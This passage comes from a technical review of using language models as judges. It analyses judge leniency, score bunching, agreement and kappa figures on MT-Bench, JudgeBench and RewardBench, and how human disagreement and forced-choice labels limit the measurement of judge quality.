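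| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale gives fewer ties, but whether that helps depends on the judge. Llama 3 70B resolved most of the broken ties correctly. For InternLM2.5 20B, correct and incorrect orderings increased by almost the same amount, as they would if it had broken the ties at random.

Random variation also matters more when marks are crowded together. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled each rating ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common mark only 70–80% of the time. One-point changes have little effect on the ranking if marks range from 2 to 9, but they can easily reverse the order of a 7 and an 8.

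One remedy is to average the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each, instead of using only the mark it prints. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the response gets 8.4. This avoids breaking ties arbitrarily, and it improved average accuracy on pairwise tests by up to 5 points. It doesn't correct leniency, because the average will still be too high if the judge favors generous marks.

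### Judges fail too little bad work

Judges can be lenient even when they have what they need to find the errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. There is no answer key because many different comments can help a student, but a judge can check a comment against the program and the assignment. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

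Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this pattern **agreeableness bias**. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but passed the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

Adding more judges helped little. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A stricter rule, which rejected a comment if at least four judges objected, caught 30.9%. A majority vote can't make up for judges that each miss most of the errors. If each of the 14 had caught a quarter of the invalid comments independently of the others, the majority would have caught fewer than 5% of them. The actual 19.2% suggests that the judges tended to catch the same errors.

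The bias is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback (sensitivity) and rejects 25% of invalid feedback (specificity) matches the human labels about 91% of the time. A judge that accepts everything matches them 92.5% of the time.

To see how the bias affects a model's score, let p be the true share of good responses. The judge passes most of the good ones and some of the bad ones:

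observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 60% of a model's responses are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40, so it passes 95% of the good responses and 60% of the bad ones. The good responses contribute 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the pass rate, and the bad ones contribute 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The judge therefore reports a pass rate of 81%, which is 21 points too high.

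The same judge is wrong by different amounts for different models:

| Truly good responses | Reported pass rate | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70.5% | +40.5 |
| 60% | 81.0% | +21.0 |
| 90% | 91.5% | +1.5 |
| 95% | 93.3% | −1.7 |

Weak models gain the most because they produce more bad responses for the judge to miss, so the models' scores move closer together. Every real difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.35 here, so a 30-point gap between two models appears as 10.5 points. A team comparing an old model with a much better one could conclude that little had changed.

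When more than about 92% of responses are truly good, this judge becomes slightly too harsh, because so few are bad that the good ones it wrongly fails outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passes. The code-feedback study was close to that point, with 92.5% of the feedback valid. A typical judge would report about 94% there, so being very poor at spotting bad feedback inflates the reported rate by only about 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at spotting bad feedback, but its figures imply it would report about 81%, which is far too low.

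The calculation assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. Jain and colleagues make this assumption when they invert the formula to estimate p, and they call it strong. It could fail if better models make subtler mistakes, which would lower the judge's specificity on the models people most want to evaluate.

### When to expect leniency

AI judges are most likely to be lenient when a response is fluent, its errors are factual, and the judge has neither the answer nor the knowledge to work it out. They inflate marks most when many of the responses are bad. Under other conditions, they can be stricter than people.

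A narrow answer key is one such condition. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law that the public had sent to the National Fire Agency. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the agency's official reply. Two of the researchers also rated GPT-4o's own answers, with access to the official reply and the relevant statutes.

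| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge failed it | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People passed 72.0% of the answers and the judge passed 62.1%. The judge's specificity was about 97% and its sensitivity 85%, almost the reverse of the pattern in the code-feedback study. Many of the answers it wrongly failed were graded against short official replies. The judge treated the reply as the complete standard and penalised answers that gave more specific details. The same problem occurred with the Jamaica question. This result doesn't contradict the evidence that judges are lenient without a key, because this judge had one.

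The results in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) are harder to reconcile with a general tendency to leniency. Three judges marked seven sets of material, including learner essays, chatbot replies and dialogues, using written criteria but no answer key. People had rated the same material on ordered levels. On six of the seven sets, all three judges gave lower marks than people on average. The gap was largest on essays by learners of English, where people put 36.3% of the marks in the top two of five levels and no judge put more than 4.2% there. Some of that gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and the study rounded them up, which raised the human marks by about a quarter of a level on average.

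Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, though they call this explanation exploratory. It is plausible for the essays, because the top level of the grammar scale refers to native-like writing, and a judge that applies the phrase literally will rarely award it to a learner. Learners' mistakes are also visible on the page, unlike a false claim about banknotes. So a judge may well mark too low, even without a key, when the written levels are demanding and the work is plainly imperfect.

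Essay marks can also bunch in the middle of the scale. On essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, *MAGIC* (2025) finds that a small judge, Gemma 3 12B, gave marks close to the average while human markers used the full range. Bunching makes a judge lenient on weak essays and strict on strong ones. Suppose a judge starts from 60 out of 100 and moves only half as far from it as a person would. An essay that deserves 30 gets 45, and one that deserves 90 gets 75. One study of psychology essays, reviewed in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), found that machine marks were higher than instructors' on weak work and lower on strong work. Whether a judge that bunches its marks looks lenient overall depends on how strong the essays are.

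AI judges can avoid marking too high or too low, at least on average. When they marked essays from Estonia's national school-leaving exams against rubrics from the curriculum, their marks always stayed within the range of the human scores, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026).

The choice of judge also matters. In the study of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, five judges marked up to 302 responses using the same rubrics as the native-speaking experts. The signed error in the table is the judge's mark minus the expert's, averaged over all responses, so a positive number means the judge was more lenient. The absolute error ignores the direction of the difference. Both errors are in percentage points of the rubric's maximum. The experts' average mark was 36.2%.

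| Judge | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

Four of the five judges were lenient even with a rubric. Grok 4.3 had a small signed error only because its large errors in both directions mostly cancelled out.

The design of the rubrics biases these results towards leniency. Experts added penalties to a rubric only for errors they had already found in that response. A judge could miss a penalty, which raises the mark, but could not impose one that the expert had rejected. Each response also had only one expert, and Abdoli and colleagues report that the Egyptian experts marked more generously than the Iraqi ones. The differences between judges are more informative than each judge's exact distance from zero, although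 Gemini and Grok marked fewer responses because no judge marked a model from its own company.

Differences between judges can be much larger than this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most generous judge's marks averaged 219 points higher than the harshest judge's. All 12 judges' marks had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, but these don't reflect the gap, because adding 200 points to every mark leaves a correlation unchanged. On a set of English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

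A judge's marks can also change between versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same providers, and the average mark shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. A measurement of a judge's leniency therefore applies only to the version tested.

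## Why did judges agree with people more often on chat sets than on answer-keyed sets?

In chat sets, one response in a pair was often visibly better than the other, so a judge needed little skill to agree with people. JudgeBench, an answer-keyed set, pairs a right answer with a wrong one in the same style, so the judge has to work out which is right. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with people on 83.2% of pairs from MT-Bench, a chat set, but picked the right answer on only 66.7% of JudgeBench pairs. The strongest newer judges do better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 96.4% on JudgeBench and 84.9% on MT-Bench. Its MT-Bench score is barely higher than GPT-4o's, partly because people disagree about which chat response is better, so no judge can agree with all of them.

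### Four sets and their labels

| Set | The two responses | What settles the right verdict | Tied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers from two of six models | Votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers from two anonymous models | The vote of the user who asked | Yes |
| RewardBench | A chosen and a rejected response | How the pair was built, plus a human check | No |
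| JudgeBench | A right and a wrong answer from one model | The answer key or test program of the source dataset | No |

Zheng and colleagues built the first two sets, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories. Not all of the questions are open-ended. The categories include writing and roleplay, but also mathematics and coding, where raters could sometimes look at a reference solution. The answers came from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Raters cast about 3,000 votes, each for one answer or a tie, and were told to use ties sparingly. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users ask two unnamed models any question and vote for the better answer. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the team sampled 3,000 of them to test judges.

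*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which score each response and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. It can also test ordinary judges. Its 2,985 pairs of responses are divided into four groups: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The team looked for pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a factual error in the other, because disagreement between annotators had limited accuracy on older preference sets to between 60% and 70%. RewardBench therefore avoids much of the disagreement found in MT-Bench.

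*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) takes its questions from difficult datasets that come with answer keys or test programs. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, they tend to look alike, and a judge can't rely on one being more polished. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). A JudgeBench score measures how often a judge agrees with the key, not with people.

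### The "over 80%" result

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did a lot to make AI judges respectable.

| Who is compared | Ties kept | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% |
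| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Dropping ties therefore removes two kinds of difficult pairs, those where people couldn't pick a better answer and those where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order.

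Counting only the comparisons where GPT-4 and the person both had a clear preference cuts the number on the first turn of MT-Bench from 1,343 to 859 and raises agreement from 66% to 85%. GPT-4 matched people on about 886 of the full set and about 730 of the smaller one, so it matched them on only about 156 of the 484 excluded comparisons, or about a third. The 85% figure may be enough for ranking models, since ties do little to separate them, but it is less useful for someone who wants a judge to recognise when two answers are equally good.

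### The old pattern and its reversal

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench in March and April 2026, using the same comparison template. The table shows six of the judges and excludes ties.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
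| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |

Seven of the 21 judges were exceptions and scored higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. More notably, the judges' scores were much closer together on MT-Bench (78.8% to 85.1%) than on JudgeBench (64.5% to 96.4%). GPT-4's 85% from 2023 would still be near the top on MT-Bench, although removing verdicts that GPT-4 had reversed raised that score. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench by Cohen's kappa and 20th on JudgeBench, so a team that chose it for its chat results could get a poor judge of correctness.

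*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that the gap between old and new models was just as uneven across benchmarks. GPT-4.1 scored 90.9% on a sample of 1,500 RewardBench pairs and 71.7% on JudgeBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% and 93.1%, a gain of 1.6 points on RewardBench and 21.4 on JudgeBench. When the team grouped items from several benchmarks by skill, GPT-6 matched the labels on 95.9% of logic puzzles but only 83.9% of chat-quality comparisons.

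JudgeBench scores also depend on how researchers run the judge. Norman and colleagues suppressed the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, which scored 81.2%. Li and colleagues let GPT-5.4 reason at low effort, and it scored 90.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower in the second study, at 87.4% compared with 96.4% in the first. Li and colleagues asked for a verdict and probabilities with no explanation, which may have lowered Gemini's score, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure. At 87.4%, Gemini's JudgeBench score would be only slightly higher than its MT-Bench score.

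### Visible differences in quality

The six models in MT-Bench varied widely in quality. GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 8.99 out of 10 and LLaMA-13B's an average of 2.61. Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people on different pairs of models, leaving out ties. Agreement was about 70% when the two models won about equally often and nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

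The overall figure for a set therefore depends heavily on which models are in it. Equal numbers of comparisons from the two extremes would average 85%, even though the judge would be right only 70% of the time on close calls. Developers usually need a judge for close calls, because they tend to be comparing two good models.

Chat sets don't guarantee high agreement, and a different choice of pairs from the same source can give a much lower figure. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a test from Chatbot Arena votes and deliberately included pairs where people had preferred the shorter response, to catch judges that favour longer ones. GPT-4o matched 66.4% of the English votes, whereas the older GPT-4 had matched 87% of Arena votes in 2023, with ties dropped. The models in the pairs had also changed, so the selection may not explain the whole difference.

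RewardBench deliberately splits its chat pairs into an easier group, Chat, and a harder one, Chat Hard. Some Chat pairs compare an MT-Bench answer rated 10 with one rated 1, and others compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Chat Hard includes pairs in which an answer rated 7 or 8 is compared with one rated 5 or 6. Cao and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 96.1% on Chat and 76.1% on Chat Hard. Of the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues list, 18 scored above 90% on Chat, and none reached 77% on Chat Hard.

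Chat Hard results are weak evidence that judges struggle when the gap in quality narrows, because only 37 of the 456 pairs are close MT-Bench pairs. Another 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set designed to fool judges, in which the rejected response may be a fluent answer to a slightly different request. The table shows three of the subsets for two reward models.

| Chat Hard subset | Pairs | ArmoRM (8B) | Starling-RM (34B) |
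|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, rated 7–8 against 5–6 | 37 | 86.5% | 91.9% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 100 | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| LLMBar, rejected response fits a similar request | 134 | 67.9% | 31.3% |

Judges did well on the easy chat sets because the response that looked better usually was better. Scores dropped from Chat to Chat Hard mostly because of responses that look good but don't do what was asked. Both models handled the close pairs fairly well. Starling-RM's 31.3% is below the 50% expected by chance, so it usually preferred the response to the wrong request.

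Some answer-keyed pairs are easy for the same reason. In RewardBench's Reasoning group, a judge often has to tell correct code from buggy code, and it can spot the bug by reading. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 and JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities and no text, both scored 99–100% on those pairs. On JudgeBench's coding problems, where the judge has to trace what a program does, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 21.4 points. Answer-keyed pairs are hard to judge when the judge has to derive the answer, not simply because they have a key.

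Once judges do this well, a benchmark stops being informative. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original with a harder set based on new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. In a sample of 100 prompts with four responses each, GPT-6 picked the labelled best response 75.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Working out the answer

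If a judge has to derive the answer on JudgeBench, its score should depend on whether it can solve the problem. Tan and colleagues checked this by having four models both answer the questions and judge the pairs.

| Model | Solved the question | Judged the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

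Overall, the models' accuracy at solving problems is close to their accuracy at judging answers, but the two differ more within subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged better than it solved, at 75.0% against 58.9%. A wrong step in a written proof may be easier to spot than to avoid, whereas checking a program means running it in one's head. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but reasoning models, which solve such problems far better, later proved better at judging them too. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort.

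GPT-4o's 56.6% is lower than the 66.7% that Norman and colleagues measured, and the scoring rule probably explains much of the gap. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts, or two ties, as wrong. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose correctly in both orders only 25% of the time. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which is poor but well above that 25%, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing.

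JudgeBench was also hard for GPT-4o because the team chose questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. To see how much this mattered, they built a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly lower than on its own, so the disadvantage of judging one's own pairs is clear for Claude but not for GPT-4o. Claude's pairs were also harder for other models.

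Part of the earlier gap between chat and answer-keyed sets therefore arose because the answer-keyed sets used questions near the limit of what a 2024 model could do. Later models can answer most of them. Stronger judges can't improve in the same way on MT-Bench, because there is often no further fact to work out.

### How human disagreement limits agreement

Suppose that in every pair a share q of people prefer the more popular response. A judge that always picks that response will agree with a randomly chosen person with probability q, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen people will agree with probability

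q² + (1 − q)²

Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed 81% of the time on the first turn, with ties dropped. At that rate, a judge that always picked the more popular response would agree with a person about 89% of the time. This limit is lower if some pairs are more contentious than others. The team also measured the limit directly by comparing individual votes with the majority vote, and got 90%. GPT-4 scored 85%, within about five points of the limit, which leaves later judges little to gain. That is also higher than the 81% agreement between people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than a person, because siding with the majority raises a judge's score.

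When ties are included, judges have more room to improve, since individual votes matched the majority 81% of the time and GPT-4 matched people 66% of the time. Judges may still have a lot to learn about when people consider two responses equally good, and agreement figures that exclude ties can't measure that progress.

A judge can disagree with a person without being wrong. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the team showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. An explanation can persuade people without being right, but these results suggest that many of the raters' preferences were weak.

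Faulty labels can also limit agreement, even on sets meant to have one right verdict. Li and colleagues had a person check disputed labels without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. GPT-6 and JEV had tied at 92.5% on RewardBench, but GPT-6 led by 3.0 points on a subset of 400 pairs after the check, so the original labels had hidden a difference between the judges. JudgeBench's labels were more reliable. On the 69 pairs where the two judges disagreed, the checker sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and reached no decision on 11.

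### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa has the same form as Scott's π, but it estimates chance agreement from each rater's own use of the labels instead of from their average:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ hₖjₖ

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, hₖ is the share of items that people label k, and jₖ is the share that the judge labels k. The product hₖjₖ is the chance that both would give an item label k if their verdicts were independent.

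The same 85% agreement can produce different kappas, depending on how often the raters use each label. If both raters use each of two labels half the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If both give one label to 80% of the items, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53. In the extreme case, the judge that labelled all 105 responses faithful had 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.

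Balanced labels are the natural case for pairwise sets because the labels refer to position. If the better response is equally likely to come first or second, each label is correct half the time, and 85% agreement means a kappa of about 0.70.

### Does chance explain the gap on MT-Bench?

Norman and colleagues report much lower kappas than this on MT-Bench. For every judge, exact-match agreement exceeds kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points, a gap they call "kappa deflation". They attribute it to chance agreement on three balanced labels (A, B and tie) and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

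The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. With three balanced labels, chance agreement is one third, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77. The paper reports 0.511. To produce that kappa, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69, which would require a very unbalanced set where both raters used the same one label for roughly four fifths of the pairs.

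A difference in how the paper treats ties fits the numbers much better. Its definition of exact match leaves out pairs that people called a tie. It states no such exclusion for kappa, and it lists MT-Bench as having three labels. Working backwards, a kappa of 0.511 on three balanced labels corresponds to raw agreement of 0.333 + 0.511 × 0.667, or about 67%. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same pair of figures for GPT-4, 66% with ties and 85% without. The fall from exact match to kappa then has two parts:

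| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ties dropped | 84.9% | 80.9% |
| Raw agreement implied by kappa, ties kept | 67.4% | 59.7% |
| Kappa | 0.511 | 0.396 |
| Fall from restoring ties, in points | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| Fall from correcting for chance, in points | 16.3 | 20.1 |

These two judges have the smallest and largest gaps in the study, and chance accounts for about half of each. The split between ties and chance assumes equal use of the three labels, which is unlikely because raters had instructions to avoid ties, but unequal use would change the split little. If both the people and the judge called a fifth of the pairs ties, Gemini's fall would be 16.2 points from ties and 17.6 from chance.

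The paper's comparison between benchmarks points the same way. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the gap that chance alone should produce:

pₒ − κ = (1 − pₒ) × pₑ / (1 − pₑ)

With two balanced labels, the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement equals the share of items on which the raters disagree. With three balanced labels, it is half that share. Chance should therefore produce a smaller gap on MT-Bench, which has three labels, than on the two-label sets at the same level of agreement. But Norman and colleagues found the largest average gap on MT-Bench, 38.6 points, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance explains most of the gap on RewardBench, which has no tied labels. GPT-4o disagreed with 11.7% of the labels there, and its gap was 13.8 points.

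Even JudgeBench shows signs of the same problem. Its labels contain no ties, so Gemini's 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93 if the labels are balanced, but the paper reports 0.841. Both figures would fit if Gemini had called about 5% of the pairs ties and the exact-match figure had excluded them. Its accuracy on all 350 pairs would then be about 92%, still far above GPT-4o's. Recalculating both measures from the individual verdicts on the same pairs would show whether this explanation is right.

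Raw agreement can still mislead, because 85% sounds better than a kappa of 0.70. But the 85% on MT-Bench doesn't convert to a kappa of 0.48. The kappa of 0.70 measures how well a judge matches clear preferences, while the one near 0.5 also covers how well it recognises ties. Comparing 85% with 0.48 therefore makes the effect of chance look about twice as large as it is.

The treatment of ties also affects how complete the reversal looks. Seven of the 21 judges did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench by exact match, and 15 did by kappa. GPT-5.4 is one of the eight judges that did better on MT-Bench by exact match but better on JudgeBench by kappa. Its exact match was 83.6% on MT-Bench and 81.2% on JudgeBench, while its kappa was 0.457 on MT-Bench and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

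## What counts as a correct verdict when people disagree?

Researchers usually treat the pooled label as the correct verdict, even when individual ratings varied widely. This makes sense if the raters were all looking for the same answer and a few made mistakes, but less sense if they understood the question differently or wanted different things from a response. In that case, a judge's rating can differ from the label and still be one that many careful people would accept.

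### Why people disagree

People make mistakes, especially when they compare long or similar answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to a sample of 50 questions. Each pair went to two students, who saw the answers in opposite orders. When six models of very different ability had written the answers, the two students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs, and each comparison took 7.3 minutes. When one model had written all six answers, the verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of pairs, and each comparison took 10.4 minutes.

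Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard. The students often disagreed, but no student judged the same pair twice, so a disagreement could mean that one of them was careless or that they had different tastes. On the closely matched answers, an average of 6.5 of the 30 verdicts per question had to change before they fitted any single ranking. Those contradictions could also come from carelessness, or from combining the verdicts of several students whose tastes were each consistent but different.

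Experts disagree too. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment and a later estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective.

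Raters sometimes disagree because they read the instructions differently. If they have to decide whether an explanation of why the sky is blue is "complete", one rater may take that to mean complete enough for a ten-year-old, while another expects a mention of colour vision. They can reach different verdicts even when both apply their own reading carefully.

People can also agree on what two responses are like but disagree on which is better. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked seven people to compare responses overall and on individual qualities, such as clarity or level of detail. On 21 pairs that had divided AI judges, the raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on the individual qualities 92.8% of the time. AI judges showed the same pattern. When 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts, all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that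 gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer A more insightful. They still split 8 to 11 on which answer was better.

Some of these splits reflect disagreement about facts, where one side is wrong, and not just different priorities. When two AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues themselves warn that disagreement alone doesn't make a question subjective.

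Finally, a rater may find two ratings equally reasonable and have to pick one, so two people with the same opinion can give different ratings.

Asking the same people again, or changing what they are asked, would help to separate these causes:

| Cause | If the same person rates the item again | What would reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rating may change | More time, or more raters |
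| Different readings of the instructions | The rating usually stays the same | Clearer instructions |
| Different priorities | The rating usually stays the same | Telling raters which qualities matter most |
| A forced choice between two reasonable ratings | The rating may change | Letting raters mark both |

### Marking every reasonable rating

Guerdan and colleagues focus on forced choices, where each rater must select one option, as most validation sets require. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. For a yes/no question, that can be Yes, No, or both.

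Forced choices can hide large differences in opinion. For example, two groups of raters might have to say whether a chatbot's reply is suitable for a general audience. In the flexible group, many raters find both answers reasonable and pick one at random, while in the divided group, each rater accepts only one answer.

| | Flexible group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 40% | 70% |
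| Accept both | 60% | 0% |
| Accept only No | 0% | 30% |
| Choose Yes when they must pick one | 70% | 70% |
| Would accept No | 60% | 30% |

Both groups produce the same pooled label, Yes, and the same 70–30 split. But suppose a moderation service hides any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call unsuitable. It should hide the reply in the flexible group's case and show it in the divided group's, but it cannot use the forced choices to distinguish the two cases.

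They can also make a good judge look bad. A judge that finds both answers reasonable, but picks No whenever it has to choose, will disagree with the flexible group's label every time, even though 60% of that group also finds both answers reasonable.

The arithmetic shows what is missing:

share choosing Yes = a + f × b

When raters must choose Yes or No, the evaluator sees only the total share who pick Yes. That total combines raters who accept only Yes with those who accept both answers but pick Yes. If raters who accept both pick Yes half the time, a total of 70% is compatible with anywhere from 30% to 60% of raters accepting No. If that rate is unknown, the range is 30% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal which sets of answers raters accept only if the task has a separate option for each possible set.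 A yes/no task would need a third option, Maybe, with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues took 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Commercial models acted as judges and rated each item repeatedly in both forced-choice and response-set formats. For each way of measuring agreement, the researchers picked the judge with the best score and tested how well it decided which responses to filter out and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. In the published version, which covers nine models, they report that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

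On a toxicity task in the preprint, which covered eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices. Mistral Small ranked seventh on that measure but first by response sets. Such reversals happen because judges resolve borderline cases differently from people and from one another. When judges had called a summary not fluent, the chance that they would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 across models.

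The 31% figure is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about how often raters would have accepted both options. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the team varied the chance that a person who picked the negative option would also accept the positive one, using the range it had measured in the judges. When that chance was low, selecting judges with the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of ratings instead of a single label, worked almost as well as selecting them with response sets. The gap widened once the chance passed about 0.2 to 0.3.

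The test also favours response sets by design, because the team scored both practical jobs against them. Guerdan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that whoever uses the judge should decide how to handle borderline items. A moderator may want to hide anything that could reasonably count as toxic, whereas a rater forced to choose may have labelled a borderline response non-toxic. The argument is good when the job is moderation, but weaker when the user wants to know which of two acceptable answers people prefer, since a forced choice measures that directly.

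### Comparing the judge with a person

Pooled labels create a different problem when researchers test whether a judge is as good as a person. They often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled label to people's agreement with one another. If the judge's agreement is as high, they conclude that the judge can replace a human rater.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this comparison favours the judge. Suppose six people mark a set of answers. Half of the variance in each person's marks comes from the quality of the answers, and the other half is random error. Any two people's marks will then have a correlation of 0.50. If a judge's marks contain as much random error as a person's, they will have a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of the six. This is higher than 0.50 only because the six people's errors partly cancel out in the average.

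The remedy is to test a person the same way. He et al. hold out each rater in turn and compare that rater's marks with the median of the others'. In the example, a held-out person's marks would also correlate at about 0.65 with the average of the other five, so the judge's apparent advantage disappears.

They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were spread over the items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means that ratings of the same item differ more than expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, while Cohen's kappa compares two. The version used here also treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

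The study reanalyses three software-engineering datasets. For each, it uses the judge that agreed best with people in the original study. One dataset has three ratings for each of 1,163 short code summaries. Another has six ratings for each of 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers record what they changed and why. The last has 124 pieces of Java code that nine students rated for readability.

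| What the raters marked | Judge | Judge and pooled label | People with one another | Held-out person and the others |
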